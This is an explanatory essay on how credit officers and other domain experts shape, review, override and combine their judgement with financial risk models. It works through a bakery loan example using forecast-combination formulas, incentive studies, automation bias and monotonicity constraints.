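# Keeping Domain Experts in the Loop for Financial AI

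## Where experts enter a financial model

Banks, lenders and investment firms use statistical models to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, which payments look fraudulent and how the price of a security may move. Experts who work alongside these models have working knowledge of the financial matter each model covers. They include credit officers, analysts, traders and fraud investigators. They can build what they know into a model before anyone uses it, and check or change its output afterwards. Firms that keep experts involved usually hope for more transparency, meaning that an outsider can find out what decided a case, why, and who answers for it. They also hope for robustness, meaning that decisions hold up when the data are poor, when conditions change or when the model is wrong.

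*Evolution of Financial AI* (Asaad, 2026) describes a different role for people with each of three kinds of AI. With a predictive model, which turns data about a case into a number such as a chance of default, they interpret the output. With a generative system, such as a large language model, they make judgments with the help of the text or other content it produces, such as a summary of a company's accounts. With an agent, which uses software tools to carry out a series of steps and can go as far as placing an order, they supervise what it does.

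Lending shows most clearly where experts enter a financial model. Suppose a bakery asks its bank for $80,000 to open a second shop. The bank's predictive model awards points for factors such as the bakery's payment record, existing debts and years in business. It then converts the total into a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower fails to repay within a set period, usually a year. The bakery's PD is 5%, which is below the bank's cut-off of 6%, the level above which it refuses credit. Another rule sends every application with a PD between 4% and 8% to a credit officer, so an officer reviews the bakery's application. Other experts have already influenced the 5% estimate by this point.

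### Designing the model

Someone has to choose a model's data, variables and assumptions. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter on credit cards in the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for examiners, describes the classic procedure in text dating back to 2007. Modellers start with sometimes hundreds of characteristics and keep the few that seem to predict repayment. Then they assign points to each possible answer, which may be the hardest part.

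*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US bank agencies issued jointly in April 2026, describes model development as partly a matter of judgement, because the developer's choices shape the inputs, the assumptions and the method. The people who will use the model can supply business context. In the bakery's case, a credit officer might point out that a shop's December cash balance is a poor guide to its March balance, or that late payments to flour suppliers tend to come before late payments to the bank. She might insist on the assumption that more debt never lowers the PD, other things equal. She might also ask whose loans the model was trained on, since a model built on the records of large manufacturers may misestimate the risk of lending to a shop with six employees.

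### Labelling and correcting the data

A scoring model learns from past loans that someone has sorted into good and bad, and deciding where to draw the line takes judgement. According to the FDIC, lenders to low-risk card customers normally count an account as bad once it is 90 days overdue, but definitions differ from bank to bank. A café might pay four months late because roadworks closed its street, then repay in full. Whoever writes the definition decides whether the model learns from that loan as a bad one.

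Experts also know where the records go wrong. The FDIC notes, for example, that some banks have not reported their customers' credit limits to the credit bureaus, the firms that collect repayment histories. The scoring formula may then use a customer's highest past balance in place of the missing limit. This makes the customer seem to have used up most of the available credit, which lowers the score. Nothing in the data file marks this as an error, but a person who knows where the figure came from can correct it.

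The bank cannot correct one gap in its data, because it observes repayment only for the loans it granted and never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. This is called the selective labels problem. Lenders usually fill the gap with assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved, a step called reject inference. According to the FDIC, a typical development sample has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad accounts and about 750 rejected applicants whose outcomes are guessed in this way. Lending to everyone for a while would show the real outcomes, but the losses would normally exceed the value of the better model.

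### Deciding the case

The officer who opens the bakery's file is the reviewer, who sees the model's output on a case and can accept, change or reject it. The rule that sent her the file is a simple form of deferral, in which the system chooses which cases go to a person.

An expert can add mostly soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as data. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, contrast a record of bills paid on time, which anyone can check, with a loan officer's belief that a borrower is honest, which rests on many meetings and on the officer's own standards. A bank can turn that belief into a score from one to five, but a three must then mean the same thing to everyone who reads it, and some of the context is lost.

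The European Banking Authority's (EBA's) *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017) list several ways her judgement can affect the result at banks in the European Union. (LGD, or loss given default, is the share of a loan that the bank loses if the borrower fails.) She can grade a qualitative input, such as the quality of the bakery's management. She can replace an input, such as a turnover figure from before the bakery won a contract to supply a hospital. Or she can leave the inputs alone and change the result.

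An override, in the narrow sense, is a person's change to the model's output or decision on a single case. The EBA also uses the word for changes to the model's inputs. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, sorts overrides by direction. A low-side override approves an applicant the model would decline, and a high-side override declines an applicant the model would approve. The names fit a scale where a high score means a safe borrower. With a PD of 5% and a cut-off of 6%, the bakery passes, so the officer's refusal of the loan would be a high-side override. If the PD were 7%, an approval would be a low-side override.

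### Watching the model after launch

If the officer approves the loan, the bank has to find out whether 5% was about right for the bakery and for every borrower like it.

In model validation, people who did not build a model test it before and during its use. Before launch, validators can run the model on past loans that the modellers kept aside and see whether it separates good loans from bad ones. After launch, they compare its forecasts with what borrowers did. A one-year forecast takes a year to check, so they also compare the model's estimates with those from another model or data source. This gives an earlier warning, though validators can't tell from a gap between two estimates which one is wrong.

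A validator who finds a fault in a model also needs the power to get it fixed. This is the reason for effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get the model changed.

Sometimes a model has an obvious fault that will take time to fix. Suppose energy prices double, and nothing similar happened in the years covered by the model's training data. The bank's credit committee may decide to raise every PD in its food-business portfolio by half until the modellers have rebuilt the model. It does this without reviewing individual borrowers' files. An expert adjustment like this, applied to a model's output for a whole portfolio, is called an overlay or post-model adjustment.

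### Ranking and calibration

A probability of default (PD) model can have good ranking accuracy but poor calibration, or the reverse. Ranking accuracy is how well the model places riskier borrowers above safer ones. Calibration is how closely its PDs match the share of borrowers who default.

Ranking accuracy measures how often a borrower who defaulted had a higher probability of default (PD) than one who repaid. Suppose six past loans had PDs of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 12%, and the 5% and 12% loans defaulted. Pairing each of the two defaulters with each of the four borrowers who repaid gives eight pairs. The defaulter had the higher PD in every pair except the one matching the 5% defaulter with the 8% borrower who repaid, so ranking accuracy is 7/8, or 0.875. Statisticians call this figure the area under the curve (AUC). Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives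 1. Some banks quote the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one, or 0.75 here.

Calibration is separate from ranking. The six PDs add up to 31%, so the model implied about 0.3 defaults, but two occurred. Six loans are far too few to judge a model, but the same can happen on a large scale. The FDIC gives the example of a score at which one borrower in 20 should go bad and five in 20 do. If every PD is too low by that same factor, multiplying them all by five corrects the calibration. The AUC stays the same because the order of the borrowers does not change.

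The bakery's bank could use ranking alone to lend to its safest hundred applicants, but it also needs calibration to set an interest rate or a meaningful cut-off. If a default would cost the bank the whole $80,000, the expected loss on the bakery is $4,000 at a 5% probability of default and $20,000 at 25%. At 25%, the application is also far from the cut-off.

An override changes one borrower's position relative to the rest, so it can improve or worsen the ranking. An overlay that multiplies every probability of default in the portfolio by the same factor can only change the calibration.

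### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

Strictly, "human in the loop" means that no decision takes effect until a person acts on it, though people often use the phrase for any system that involves a person. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under full automation, nobody watches the individual decisions.

| Arrangement | Lending | Trading |
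|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A model recommends a decision on the bakery's loan; the bank commits to nothing until an officer approves | A model proposes a list of trades; no order goes out until the portfolio manager approves it |
| Human on the loop | An online lender's model grants small loans by itself; a risk officer watches the approvals and can suspend them | An algorithm sends orders by itself; a trader watches and can shut it down |
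| Full automation | A card issuer's system raises and cuts credit limits overnight, unwatched | A program returns clients' portfolios to fixed weights every night, unwatched |

Usage of "on the loop" varies. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, also applies the term to systems that call in a person only for doubtful cases, in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). One lender can also use several arrangements at once. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the German research institute HIIG, describes banks that sort loan applications by traffic light. Green applications are approved and red ones refused, and front-desk staff have no authority to change either decision. Yellow applications go to a risk analyst, who decides, so these banks have a human in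 the loop for yellow cases and full automation for the rest. Most of these German systems apply fixed if-then rules, and few learn from data.

Having a person in the loop does not guarantee a check, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, a tendency known as automation bias. The FSB calls oversight meaningful only if the person has the ability, authority and incentive to step in. An officer with ninety seconds per file and a target for approvals is formally in the loop but has little time or incentive to step in.

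### Transparency and robustness, taken apart

Transparency covers three questions, and the bakery's owner would care about them in a different order from a bank examiner.

A bank can explain a points table by printing it, but an explanation of a model that combines thousands of decision trees is usually an approximation of what the model does. If the bank refuses her, the owner wants an explanation of the decision, and the points table won't provide one if the officer refused on a hunch. Accountability requires that somebody had the authority to make the decision and that somebody can correct a mistake. This is difficult when a credit bureau supplies the data, an outside vendor supplies the model and the bank sets the cut-off, because each knows its own part of the process and perhaps nobody knows the whole.

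Robustness divides in a similar way. Bad data are the simplest case. If the credit bureau mixes up two bakeries with similar names, the score will be wrong. Changed conditions are harder to spot, because the data may be accurate. A model trained only on years of growth has no data on how borrowers behave in a recession, when, as the FDIC notes, people short of money may pay their secured debts first and their credit cards last. Model error can occur even with accurate data and stable conditions, because the formula may contain a mistake, the sample may not resemble the applicants, or the modellers may have picked a poor variable.

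A human step rarely improves all six at once. The officer who telephones the bakery and discovers the mix-up corrects bad data. If she then approves the loan because the owner impressed her, the decision may well be better, but nobody else heard the conversation it was based on. Her signature establishes who is accountable for the loan, but it does nothing about model error if automation bias leads her to sign whatever the model recommends. At the design stage, an expert who restricts the model to variables she can justify makes it easier to explain, but she also builds in error if her beliefs about small shops are out of date.

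The energy-price overlay involves a similar trade-off. It lets the bank adapt to changed conditions within days, but it raises the probability of default (PD) even for a bakery that fixed its energy price for three years. If that bakery then fails the cut-off, the reason is mostly a committee's view of the sector rather than the bakery's own accounts.

Overrides can make model error harder to find. The FDIC warns that mixing managers' judgement with a model's results can seriously compromise later validation. Suppose officers make low-side overrides only for firms they know to be sound. Those firms repay, so borrowers who missed the cut-off look safe in the bank's records. A validator who doesn't account for how the officers chose these firms will conclude that the model is too strict and recommend a looser cut-off, which would approve the firms the officers had been turning away.

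## Theory of combining a person's judgement with a model's

Suppose the model's PD for the bakery is 5%, while the credit officer, who has visited the shop and read its hospital contract, estimates 3%. The bank could use either figure or one in between. In 1969 the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best way to average two forecasts of the same quantity. Their result shows how much the officer's estimate can add to the model's, and when it adds nothing.

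### The best weighted average

The bakery has some true chance of default, which nobody observes. An estimate's error is the difference between the estimate and this true chance. Assume both estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors cancel out over many borrowers. Let s_m be the typical size of the model's error (its standard deviation) and s_h the typical size of the officer's, both in percentage points of PD. The correlation r measures how far the two errors move together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall in step.

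If the bank gives the model a weight of w and the officer the remaining 1 − w, the combined estimate is also unbiased. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, write its error variance, which is its average squared error, as

w²·s_m² + (1 − w)²·s_h² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_m·s_h

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its slope is zero at the bottom, and solving for that point gives the model's best weight:

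w = (s_h² − r·s_m·s_h) / (s_m² + s_h² − 2r·s_m·s_h)

Suppose the model has an error size of 1, the officer has an error size of 1.5, and r is 0.2. The numerator is 2.25 − 0.30 = 1.95 and the denominator is 1 + 2.25 − 0.60 = 2.65, so the model's weight is about 0.74 and the officer's is about 0.26. The combined PD for the bakery is 4.5%. The error variance falls from 1 for the model alone to about 0.82, a reduction of about 18%, even though the officer is the worse forecaster.

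If r rises to 0.67 and everything else stays the same, the formula's numerator and denominator are both 1.25, so the model's weight is 1 and the officer's opinion adds nothing. This happens whenever r equals s_m/s_h. If r is higher still, the officer's weight turns negative, because her errors tend to be in the same direction as the model's but larger. When her figure is above the model's, the model's is probably too high as well, so the bank should adjust it downward, away from hers. A bank would probably find this hard to explain to its credit officers.

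### Why different information matters more than skill

The officer in the example helps because her errors are mostly unrelated to the model's. The most likely reason is that she has information the model lacks. The table compares her with three colleagues, keeping the model's error size at 1 throughout.

| Officer | Error size | Correlation with model | Model's best weight | Cut in error variance |
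|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the shop | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 18% |
| Visits, but relies mainly on the accounts | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | None |
| Expert reader of the same accounts | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 3% |
| Rough judge with separate sources | 2.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 20% |

The expert reader of accounts is nearly as accurate as the model, but combining her judgement with the model's barely improves the estimate. The rough judge makes errors twice the size of the model's, yet improves the combined estimate more than anyone else in the table. A bank that wants value from its reviewers should therefore care more about whether they can find new information than whether they can match the model's accuracy.

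*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that sources with positively correlated errors are only as informative as a smaller number of independent sources. If five equally accurate members of a credit committee have errors that correlate at 0.5, their average is as precise as that of 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent members. However many similar members the committee adds, that number stays below two.

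*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a field experiment with 428 firms that sell to other businesses on credit and use credit limits recommended by a neural network. Letting the firms adjust those limits reduced credit risk only for customers that were private companies with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For customers with more of a public record, the model's data seems to have included most of what the firms knew.

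### When the bank has to guess the weights

The bank doesn't have the three numbers that the formula requires. It can estimate them from past loans, but with the same delay and selective labels problem as the PD model. Economists who combine forecasts have a similar difficulty. Weights estimated from data often do worse than a plain average, which they call the forecast combination puzzle.

Claeskens and colleagues explain the puzzle by treating the weight as uncertain. If the error in the weight is unrelated to the two forecasts, it increases the combined variance by the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the forecasts. In the first example, the gap has a variance of 2.65, and a plain average of model and officer has an error variance of 0.96. The bank would therefore do better with the plain average if the estimated weight typically misses by more than about 0.24.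 If it typically misses by more than about 0.26, even ignoring the officer would be better than using the estimated weight.

Leaving out the correlation and using only the two error sizes makes the weights steadier. In the example, this gives the model a weight of 0.69, and the variance is still about 0.82. The shortcut is dangerous when the officer relies on the same accounts as the model. At a correlation of 0.67, it produces a variance of 1.12, which is worse than the model alone. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) instead corrects for errors that carry over from one period to the next, and reports that this makes optimal weights competitive again. The correction suits economic forecasts, which come in regular series, but not forecasts for a first-time borrower, who has no series to correct.

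### When conditions change

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, notes that the classic result assumes error sizes that stay the same over time. They may change in a recession. Suppose the model's error size doubles to 2 because its training data came from good years, while the officer, who can see empty tables and unpaid suppliers, stays at 1.5 with a correlation of 0.2. The model's best weight falls to about 0.33. A bank that kept the old weights would still have an error variance 36% below that of the model alone, and a bank that used the new weights would have one 57% below.

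But the officer may have learned her job in the same good years. If her error size also doubles, to 3, and the correlation rises to 0.67 because both expect the old pattern to continue, her estimate again adds nothing. Combining the two estimates with the old weights then gives a result about 9% worse than the model's alone. Both estimates may also become biased. If the model and the officer both put every PD four points too low, any average of their estimates will also be four points too low.

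Whether an expert can protect a bank against changed conditions depends on where she gets her information. A loan officer who telephones borrowers every month is more likely to notice a downturn early than one who reads last year's accounts. The bank also has to decide when to shift weight from the model to the expert, usually before the defaults that would prove the model wrong have occurred.

### From a PD to a decision

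A loan officer approves or declines, so the bank needs to turn the PD into a rule. Suppose that for every $100 lent the bank earns $4 if the borrower repays and loses $46 if it defaults, after selling the ovens. With a PD of p, the expected profit is

4(1 − p) − 46p = 4 − 50p

The expected profit is zero when p is 8%, so the bank should approve below 8% and decline above it. The bakery's bank has a stricter cut-off of 6%, where a loan on these terms has an expected profit of $1 per $100. This margin can cover the cost of running the branch, or some of the uncertainty in the PD.

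An override raises expected profit when the best combined estimate falls on the other side of the break-even point from the model's. For example, a loan to a café with a model PD of 10% has an expected loss of $1 per $100. With the weights from the first example, the combined PD drops below the break-even point of 8% only if the officer's own estimate is below about 2.4%. Her estimate has to be about 2.8 points below 8% for each point the model's PD is above it. Once the model's PD passes about 11%, even an estimate of zero from her would not bring the combined PD below 8%. This supports sending officers the cases near the cut-off, and it is also the starting point for deferral algorithms, which learn from data which cases a person should take.

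A bank can use the break-even rate to test overrides as a group. If it approves 100 loans of $100 each through low-side overrides and five borrowers default, it gains 95 × $4 − 5 × $46 = $150. If ten default, it loses $100. High-side overrides are profitable if more than 8% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, but the bank cannot observe that.

All of this assumes an officer who reports her honest best estimate, makes it consistently and keeps her skill over time.

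### What the officer gains from a loan

A loan officer who earns a bonus for each loan she grants, whether or not the borrower repays, has no financial reason to follow the 8% rule.

Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a large US bank that tested paying loan officers by volume in 2005. About half the small-business loan officers in its New England division moved from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the dollars lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on speed. The bank assigned officers according to which of two old personnel systems held their records, not at random. The two groups' applications and loans had looked similar in the year before the test.

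The officers paid by volume approved 31% more loans, and their average loan was 15% larger. The scheme was meant to bring in more applications, but it did not. The approved loans looked no riskier on paper, yet defaults rose by 24%. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers had stopped acting on unfavourable soft information. The researchers could not observe that information directly, but it is hard to see what else would explain the rise in defaults.

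The bank's credit data also no longer predicted default among these loans. A default model still worked for loans of the usual size but failed for amounts outside that range. A change in officers' pay had thus weakened both the human judgement and the model at once, which is the bad case from the recession example.

An officer's incentive to gather soft information, which nobody else can directly verify, depends on more than pay. Stein (2000), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, a working paper that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2002, examines this incentive using the example of a loan officer in Little Rock. If she runs a small bank and decides where its money goes, she has good reason to get to know local firms, because she can lend on what she learns. If she works for a large bank, head office may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and cut her funds. She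 can't prove what she knows, so her work is wasted and she does less of it next time.

With hard information, the effect reverses. An officer who can document her borrowers' quality can argue for a bigger share of the bank's money, so a hierarchy may give her more reason to do research than a small bank would. Stein adds that she may overdo it, writing reports when she should be talking to borrowers. His theory complicates the weighting formula, which treats the size of the officer's errors as fixed. If the bank gives her opinion little weight, she has little reason to improve it, and her errors can then stay large enough to justify the low weight.

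Banks can change which results they pay loan officers for. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper had experienced loan officers in India make 14,675 decisions on real applications under different pay schemes. Some officers earned a reward when a loan performed and paid a penalty when it defaulted. They examined files more carefully, and profit per loan rose by up to 3.5% of the median loan size compared with a scheme of weaker rewards. Paying officers for loan volume lowered profit per loan by up to 5%.

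This is good evidence that the incentive problem is not inherent in human review, but the remedy has limits. When officers had to wait three months for their money, their effort fell by between 5% and 14%, and a one-year probability of default takes four times as long to check. Paying officers by volume also led them to give loans better risk ratings, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, so a bank that feeds such ratings into its model would be training it on inflated ratings. Competition may also keep banks from adopting the better scheme. In a theoretical model by Heider and Inderst (2012), banks under pressure from rivals ignore soft information and pay their officers as salespeople, because finding customers has become more valuable than judging them.

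### Inconsistent judgement

An honest officer may still give the same file a probability of default of 4% on Monday and 7% on Friday. Suppose this inconsistency accounts for 1.0 of her error variance of 2.25. If the bank could remove it and keep her knowledge, the best combination of her estimate and the model's would have an error variance 30% lower than the model's alone, instead of 18% lower.

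The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that statistical rules predict people's behaviour at least as well as trained clinicians do. Later studies mostly support this. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes two reviews of those studies. In one review, of 136 predictions, the rules were clearly better than the experts in 46%, about equal in 48% and clearly worse in fewer than 6%. In the other, of 48 predictions, the experts did better in 10%.

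Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argues that people are good at choosing which facts matter and recording them, but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula using the details the same doctors had recorded did.

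He also describes fitting a simple formula to an expert's past judgements and then using the formula in her place. The formula is usually more accurate than she is, apparently because it applies her policy consistently. The only published exception he knew of was a 1976 study by Robert Libby, who asked 43 loan officers to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios. The officers got 74% right on average, and the formulas built from their judgements got 72%. Lewis Goldberg then reanalysed the data after adjusting the ratios with highly skewed distributions, and found that 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the officers they were based on.

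Recht accepts Meehl's result but thinks it follows largely from how the comparison is set up. The expert and the formula get the same data, choose from a few possible outcomes, and are scored on an average over many cases. Under these conditions, a formula fitted to average past results is, almost by definition, close to the best possible predictor. Meehl himself gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A formula would predict that he will go this Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg would not.

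In lending, the averaging is reasonable because a bank depends on its average profit. The restriction to shared data is more serious, because a bank employs an officer to learn about "broken legs", the decisive facts that the model lacks. If she has seen the letter ending the bakery's lease, her error on that file is far below her usual 1.5. If it is 0.5 and uncorrelated with the model's error, the model's best weight is only 0.2. Meehl's evidence is therefore strong against an officer who reweighs the numbers in the file, but has little bearing on one who brings a new fact. It also suggests that the bank should ask the officer for the fact itself, or for a grade of the owner's management, and leave the arithmetic to a formula where it can.

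Officers may be too quick to think they have found a "broken leg", a rare fact that justifies overriding the model. An owner's confident manner can seem as decisive as a cancelled lease, so the bank would have to check afterwards which kinds of fact deserved the extra weight officers gave them.

### Lost vigilance and skill

Better models create another problem because their serious mistakes are rare. If a model makes a serious mistake on one file in 500 and an officer reviews 25 files a day, she will encounter one about once every four working weeks. The rest of the time, she is right to accept the output.

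Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this situation in factories and aircraft long before it arose in banks. She cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens there. Skills also fade without use, because people remember what they use and learn from seeing the results. She worried that the first generation of supervisors could do the job only because they had once run the process by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience.

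She also saw a contradiction in asking a person to judge whether a computer has decided correctly when the firm installed it because it decides better than a person. In the formula, the officer's error size, s_h, grows as the model's, s_m, shrinks. The correlation between their errors may also rise if the officer starts from the model's figure and adjusts it a little, as laboratory work on automation bias suggests officers will. If the officer copies the score, the correlation is 1 and the error sizes are equal, so any weighted average of the two estimates is the model's estimate.

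As remedies, Bainbridge proposed that operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift or practise on a simulator, and that automatic alarms detect rare faults. She advised against creating false failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. A bank could adapt her ideas cheaply by having officers assess some applications before they see the score. Its archive can serve as the simulator, because an officer who assesses old applications can learn within minutes which borrowers defaulted.

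A human check also suits lending better than it suits a control room. A file can wait until tomorrow, and an officer who sees only applications near the cut-off has a steady supply of real decisions. The vigilance argument applies much more strongly to a person on the loop, such as a trader watching an algorithm that has worked well for months. Bainbridge thought that if a person had to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer would have to use methods and a pace that the person could follow, even if this made it somewhat less efficient. Practice is also limited because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

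## Historical-data tests of ways to build expert knowledge into a model

A loan officer's attention fades over many routine files, but a bank can also use her knowledge before any file reaches her. If she knows that heavy debts make a shop more likely to fail, the modellers can build that into the model once, and it will apply to every applicant. Researchers usually test such techniques on past loans with known outcomes. They fit one version of the model with the expert's contribution and one without it, then compare their forecasts for loans not used to fit either version. The strength of this evidence depends on who supplied the expertise and whether the loans used for the comparison come from a different period than those used to fit the model.

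### Fixing the direction of an effect

Suppose the bakery's bank has records of 40 loans to small food shops, 20 to shops with low debts and 20 to shops with high debts. Three of the low-debt shops defaulted, and one of the high-debt shops did. A model fitted to these records gives a low-debt shop a PD of 15% and a high-debt shop a PD of 5%, so more debt appears to lower risk. With only four defaults, this may well be luck. If debt had no effect, at least three of the four defaults would still fall in the low-debt half about 30% of the time. The pattern could also appear if the bank's officers allowed large debts only to owners they trusted.

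Logistic regression, the traditional method for credit scoring, makes the mistake easy to see and block. It multiplies each of the borrower's characteristics by a number called a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a PD. A positive coefficient on debt means that more debt raises the PD, but the food-shop records produce a negative one. An expert can require the coefficient to be zero or higher, and the software then looks for the best coefficients that meet this requirement. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026), a medical study, explains that the software keeps an effect that already has the right sign and sets the coefficient to zero when the data would give it the wrong one. The debt coefficient therefore becomes zero, and both groups of shops get the average PD of 10%.

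In the constrained model, more debt no longer lowers a shop's PD, but doesn't raise it either. The bank would need more data, or a different technique, to find out how much higher a high-debt shop's PD should be.

Credit modellers often constrain the direction of a financial factor's effect in this way. Liu (2023), in *An integrated framework on human-in-the-loop risk analytics*, formalizes the practice as constrained and partially regularized logistic regression (CPR-LR), which treats expert opinions as constraints at several levels of the fitting procedure. He reports that it produced intuitive and statistically robust models in his experiments. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) applies constraints in two layers. It groups related variables into small logistic models with no negative coefficients, then combines their results under the same restriction,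 so the final risk estimate cannot fall when the risk in one group rises.

Constraints can also make the coefficients more accurate. *Oracle inequalities for sign constrained generalized linear models* (2017) compares sign-constrained logistic regression with the Lasso, a common technique that shrinks coefficients towards zero to avoid fitting noise. In simulations, the constrained version improved relative to the Lasso as the correlation between variables rose, and it tended to beat the Lasso when the correlation was close to 1 and only three variables mattered. Credit variables are correlated, since a firm with large total debts usually has large card balances too, but rarely that strongly.

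Boosted trees usually rank borrowers better than logistic regression does, but they have no single coefficient to constrain. They add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. The software applies the constraint while fitting each tree. For example, it rejects a split between borrowers with more than $50,000 of debt and the rest if the high-debt side would get a lower probability of default (PD). It also limits the values further down the tree so that later splits can't reverse the order.

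In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured how much accuracy falls under monotonicity constraints, which let the PD move in only one direction as a variable rises. He fitted boosted trees with and without the constraints to five public datasets, using three software libraries, and averaged the results across the libraries. He reported the AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the PD and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for a repayment). A lower Brier score is better. The changes below are relative, so a 2.4% fall in AUC would take a model from 0.90 to about 0.88.

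| Dataset | Training cases | Variables constrained | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (US online loans) | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer credit) | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

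On the two largest datasets, the constraints barely reduced the model's performance, which is a good trade-off for a lender that has to explain its model. The Polish result is clearly negative. Koklev attributes this to 41 constraints leaving the model too little freedom when it has only a few thousand firms to learn from. Some of the constraints' directions may also have been wrong, because a financial ratio can be a bad sign when it is either very high or very low. For example, a firm can run out of cash when its sales are growing very fast as well as when they are shrinking.

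The German result matters for the food-shop example because an expert's constraint should help most when data are scarce. Kokel, Odom and colleagues hoped for this when they designed a version of boosting for noisy, sparse data in *A Unified Framework for Knowledge Intensive Gradient Boosting*. But with 700 German loans as training data, Koklev could not distinguish any benefit or harm from chance. His benchmark supports using constraints to make a large model behave sensibly with little loss of accuracy, but it gives little support to the idea that they make up for missing data.

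Koklev also deliberately reversed every constraint, so that a higher income, for example, could only raise the PD. In one of the three libraries, this increased the average fall in AUC from 0.9% to 8.6%, and the fall on Give Me Some Credit from 0.2% to 21.2%. A bank that gets an important direction wrong should therefore notice when it tests the model. This is less reassuring where the expert and the data disagree, as they do about the food shops' debts. Koklev chose the directions himself from economic reasoning and earlier research, checked them against the training data, and left a variable unconstrained when the evidence was mixed. His procedure therefore filtered out most of the disagreements that could have shown whether the expert or the data was wrong.

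Only the Lending Club test involved a change of period. Koklev trained the models on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested them on loans from 2017 and 2018. Unlike the test years, the training years included a severe recession, so the test conditions were easier. A bank worried about the next downturn would want models trained on calmer years and tested on a recession.

Anyone can inspect a list of constraints afterwards. *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) prints one for a public dataset on home-equity credit lines, fixing a direction for 16 of the 23 variables. For example, recent applications for credit can only raise the estimated risk, and a longer credit history can only lower it. A validator could go through the list in an hour and dispute any line. The bank can use the list to promise the bakery's owner that paying off debt will never count against her, but not to explain why the bakery's PD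 is 5% rather than 4%.

### Starting estimates where defaults are few

A sign constraint is of little use to a bank that has seen no defaults. If the bank has made 300 loans to private hospitals and all were repaid, the observed default rate is 0%, but the true PD is surely higher. Even with a PD of 1%, there is about a one in 20 chance that all 300 would be repaid.

Bayesian estimation starts from an expert's belief, called a prior, and updates it with the data. The expert can state her prior as if it were a past record. If she says that her experience is worth two defaults in 200 loans, the bank adds those imaginary loans to the real ones:

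PD = (2 + 0) / (200 + 300) = 0.4%

Her prior is a Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 198. The data update the parameters to 2 and 498, which gives an average of 0.4%. This is also a weighted average of her 1% estimate and the 0% in the record, with 40% of the weight on hers. The formula for combining an officer with a model follows the same logic, and investment firms use a related method, the Black–Litterman model, to blend analysts' views with market prices.

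The expert supplies a default rate and a measure of how sure she is, and either can be wrong. The table shows the resulting PD for four experts, first with no defaults among the 300 loans and then with nine, an observed rate of 3%.

| Expert's prior | PD after 0 defaults in 300 | PD after 9 defaults in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 200 (1%) | 0.40% | 2.2% |
| 20 in 200 (10%) | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| 20 in 2,000 (1%, held with great confidence) | 0.87% | 1.3% |
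| 2 in 2,000 (0.1%, held with great confidence) | 0.09% | 0.48% |

With the pessimist who expects 10%, the bank loses good business because it charges sound hospitals too much or turns them away. The confident optimist is more dangerous, because even after nine hospitals have defaulted, the bank still puts the PD at under half a percent, about a sixth of the observed rate. Experts asked for a prior tend to think mainly about the rate, so the bank should press them just as hard on how many loans' worth of data their opinion should count as.

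A bank can also avoid an estimate of zero without consulting an expert. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, favours a neutral prior that treats every PD from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one default and one repayment to the record. For the hospitals it gives 1/302, or 0.33%, which is close to the first expert's 0.4%. With only 30 clean loans, the neutral prior gives 3.1% and the expert's prior 0.87%. Her opinion matters most when the bank has very few loans, which is also when it has almost no data to check her opinion against.

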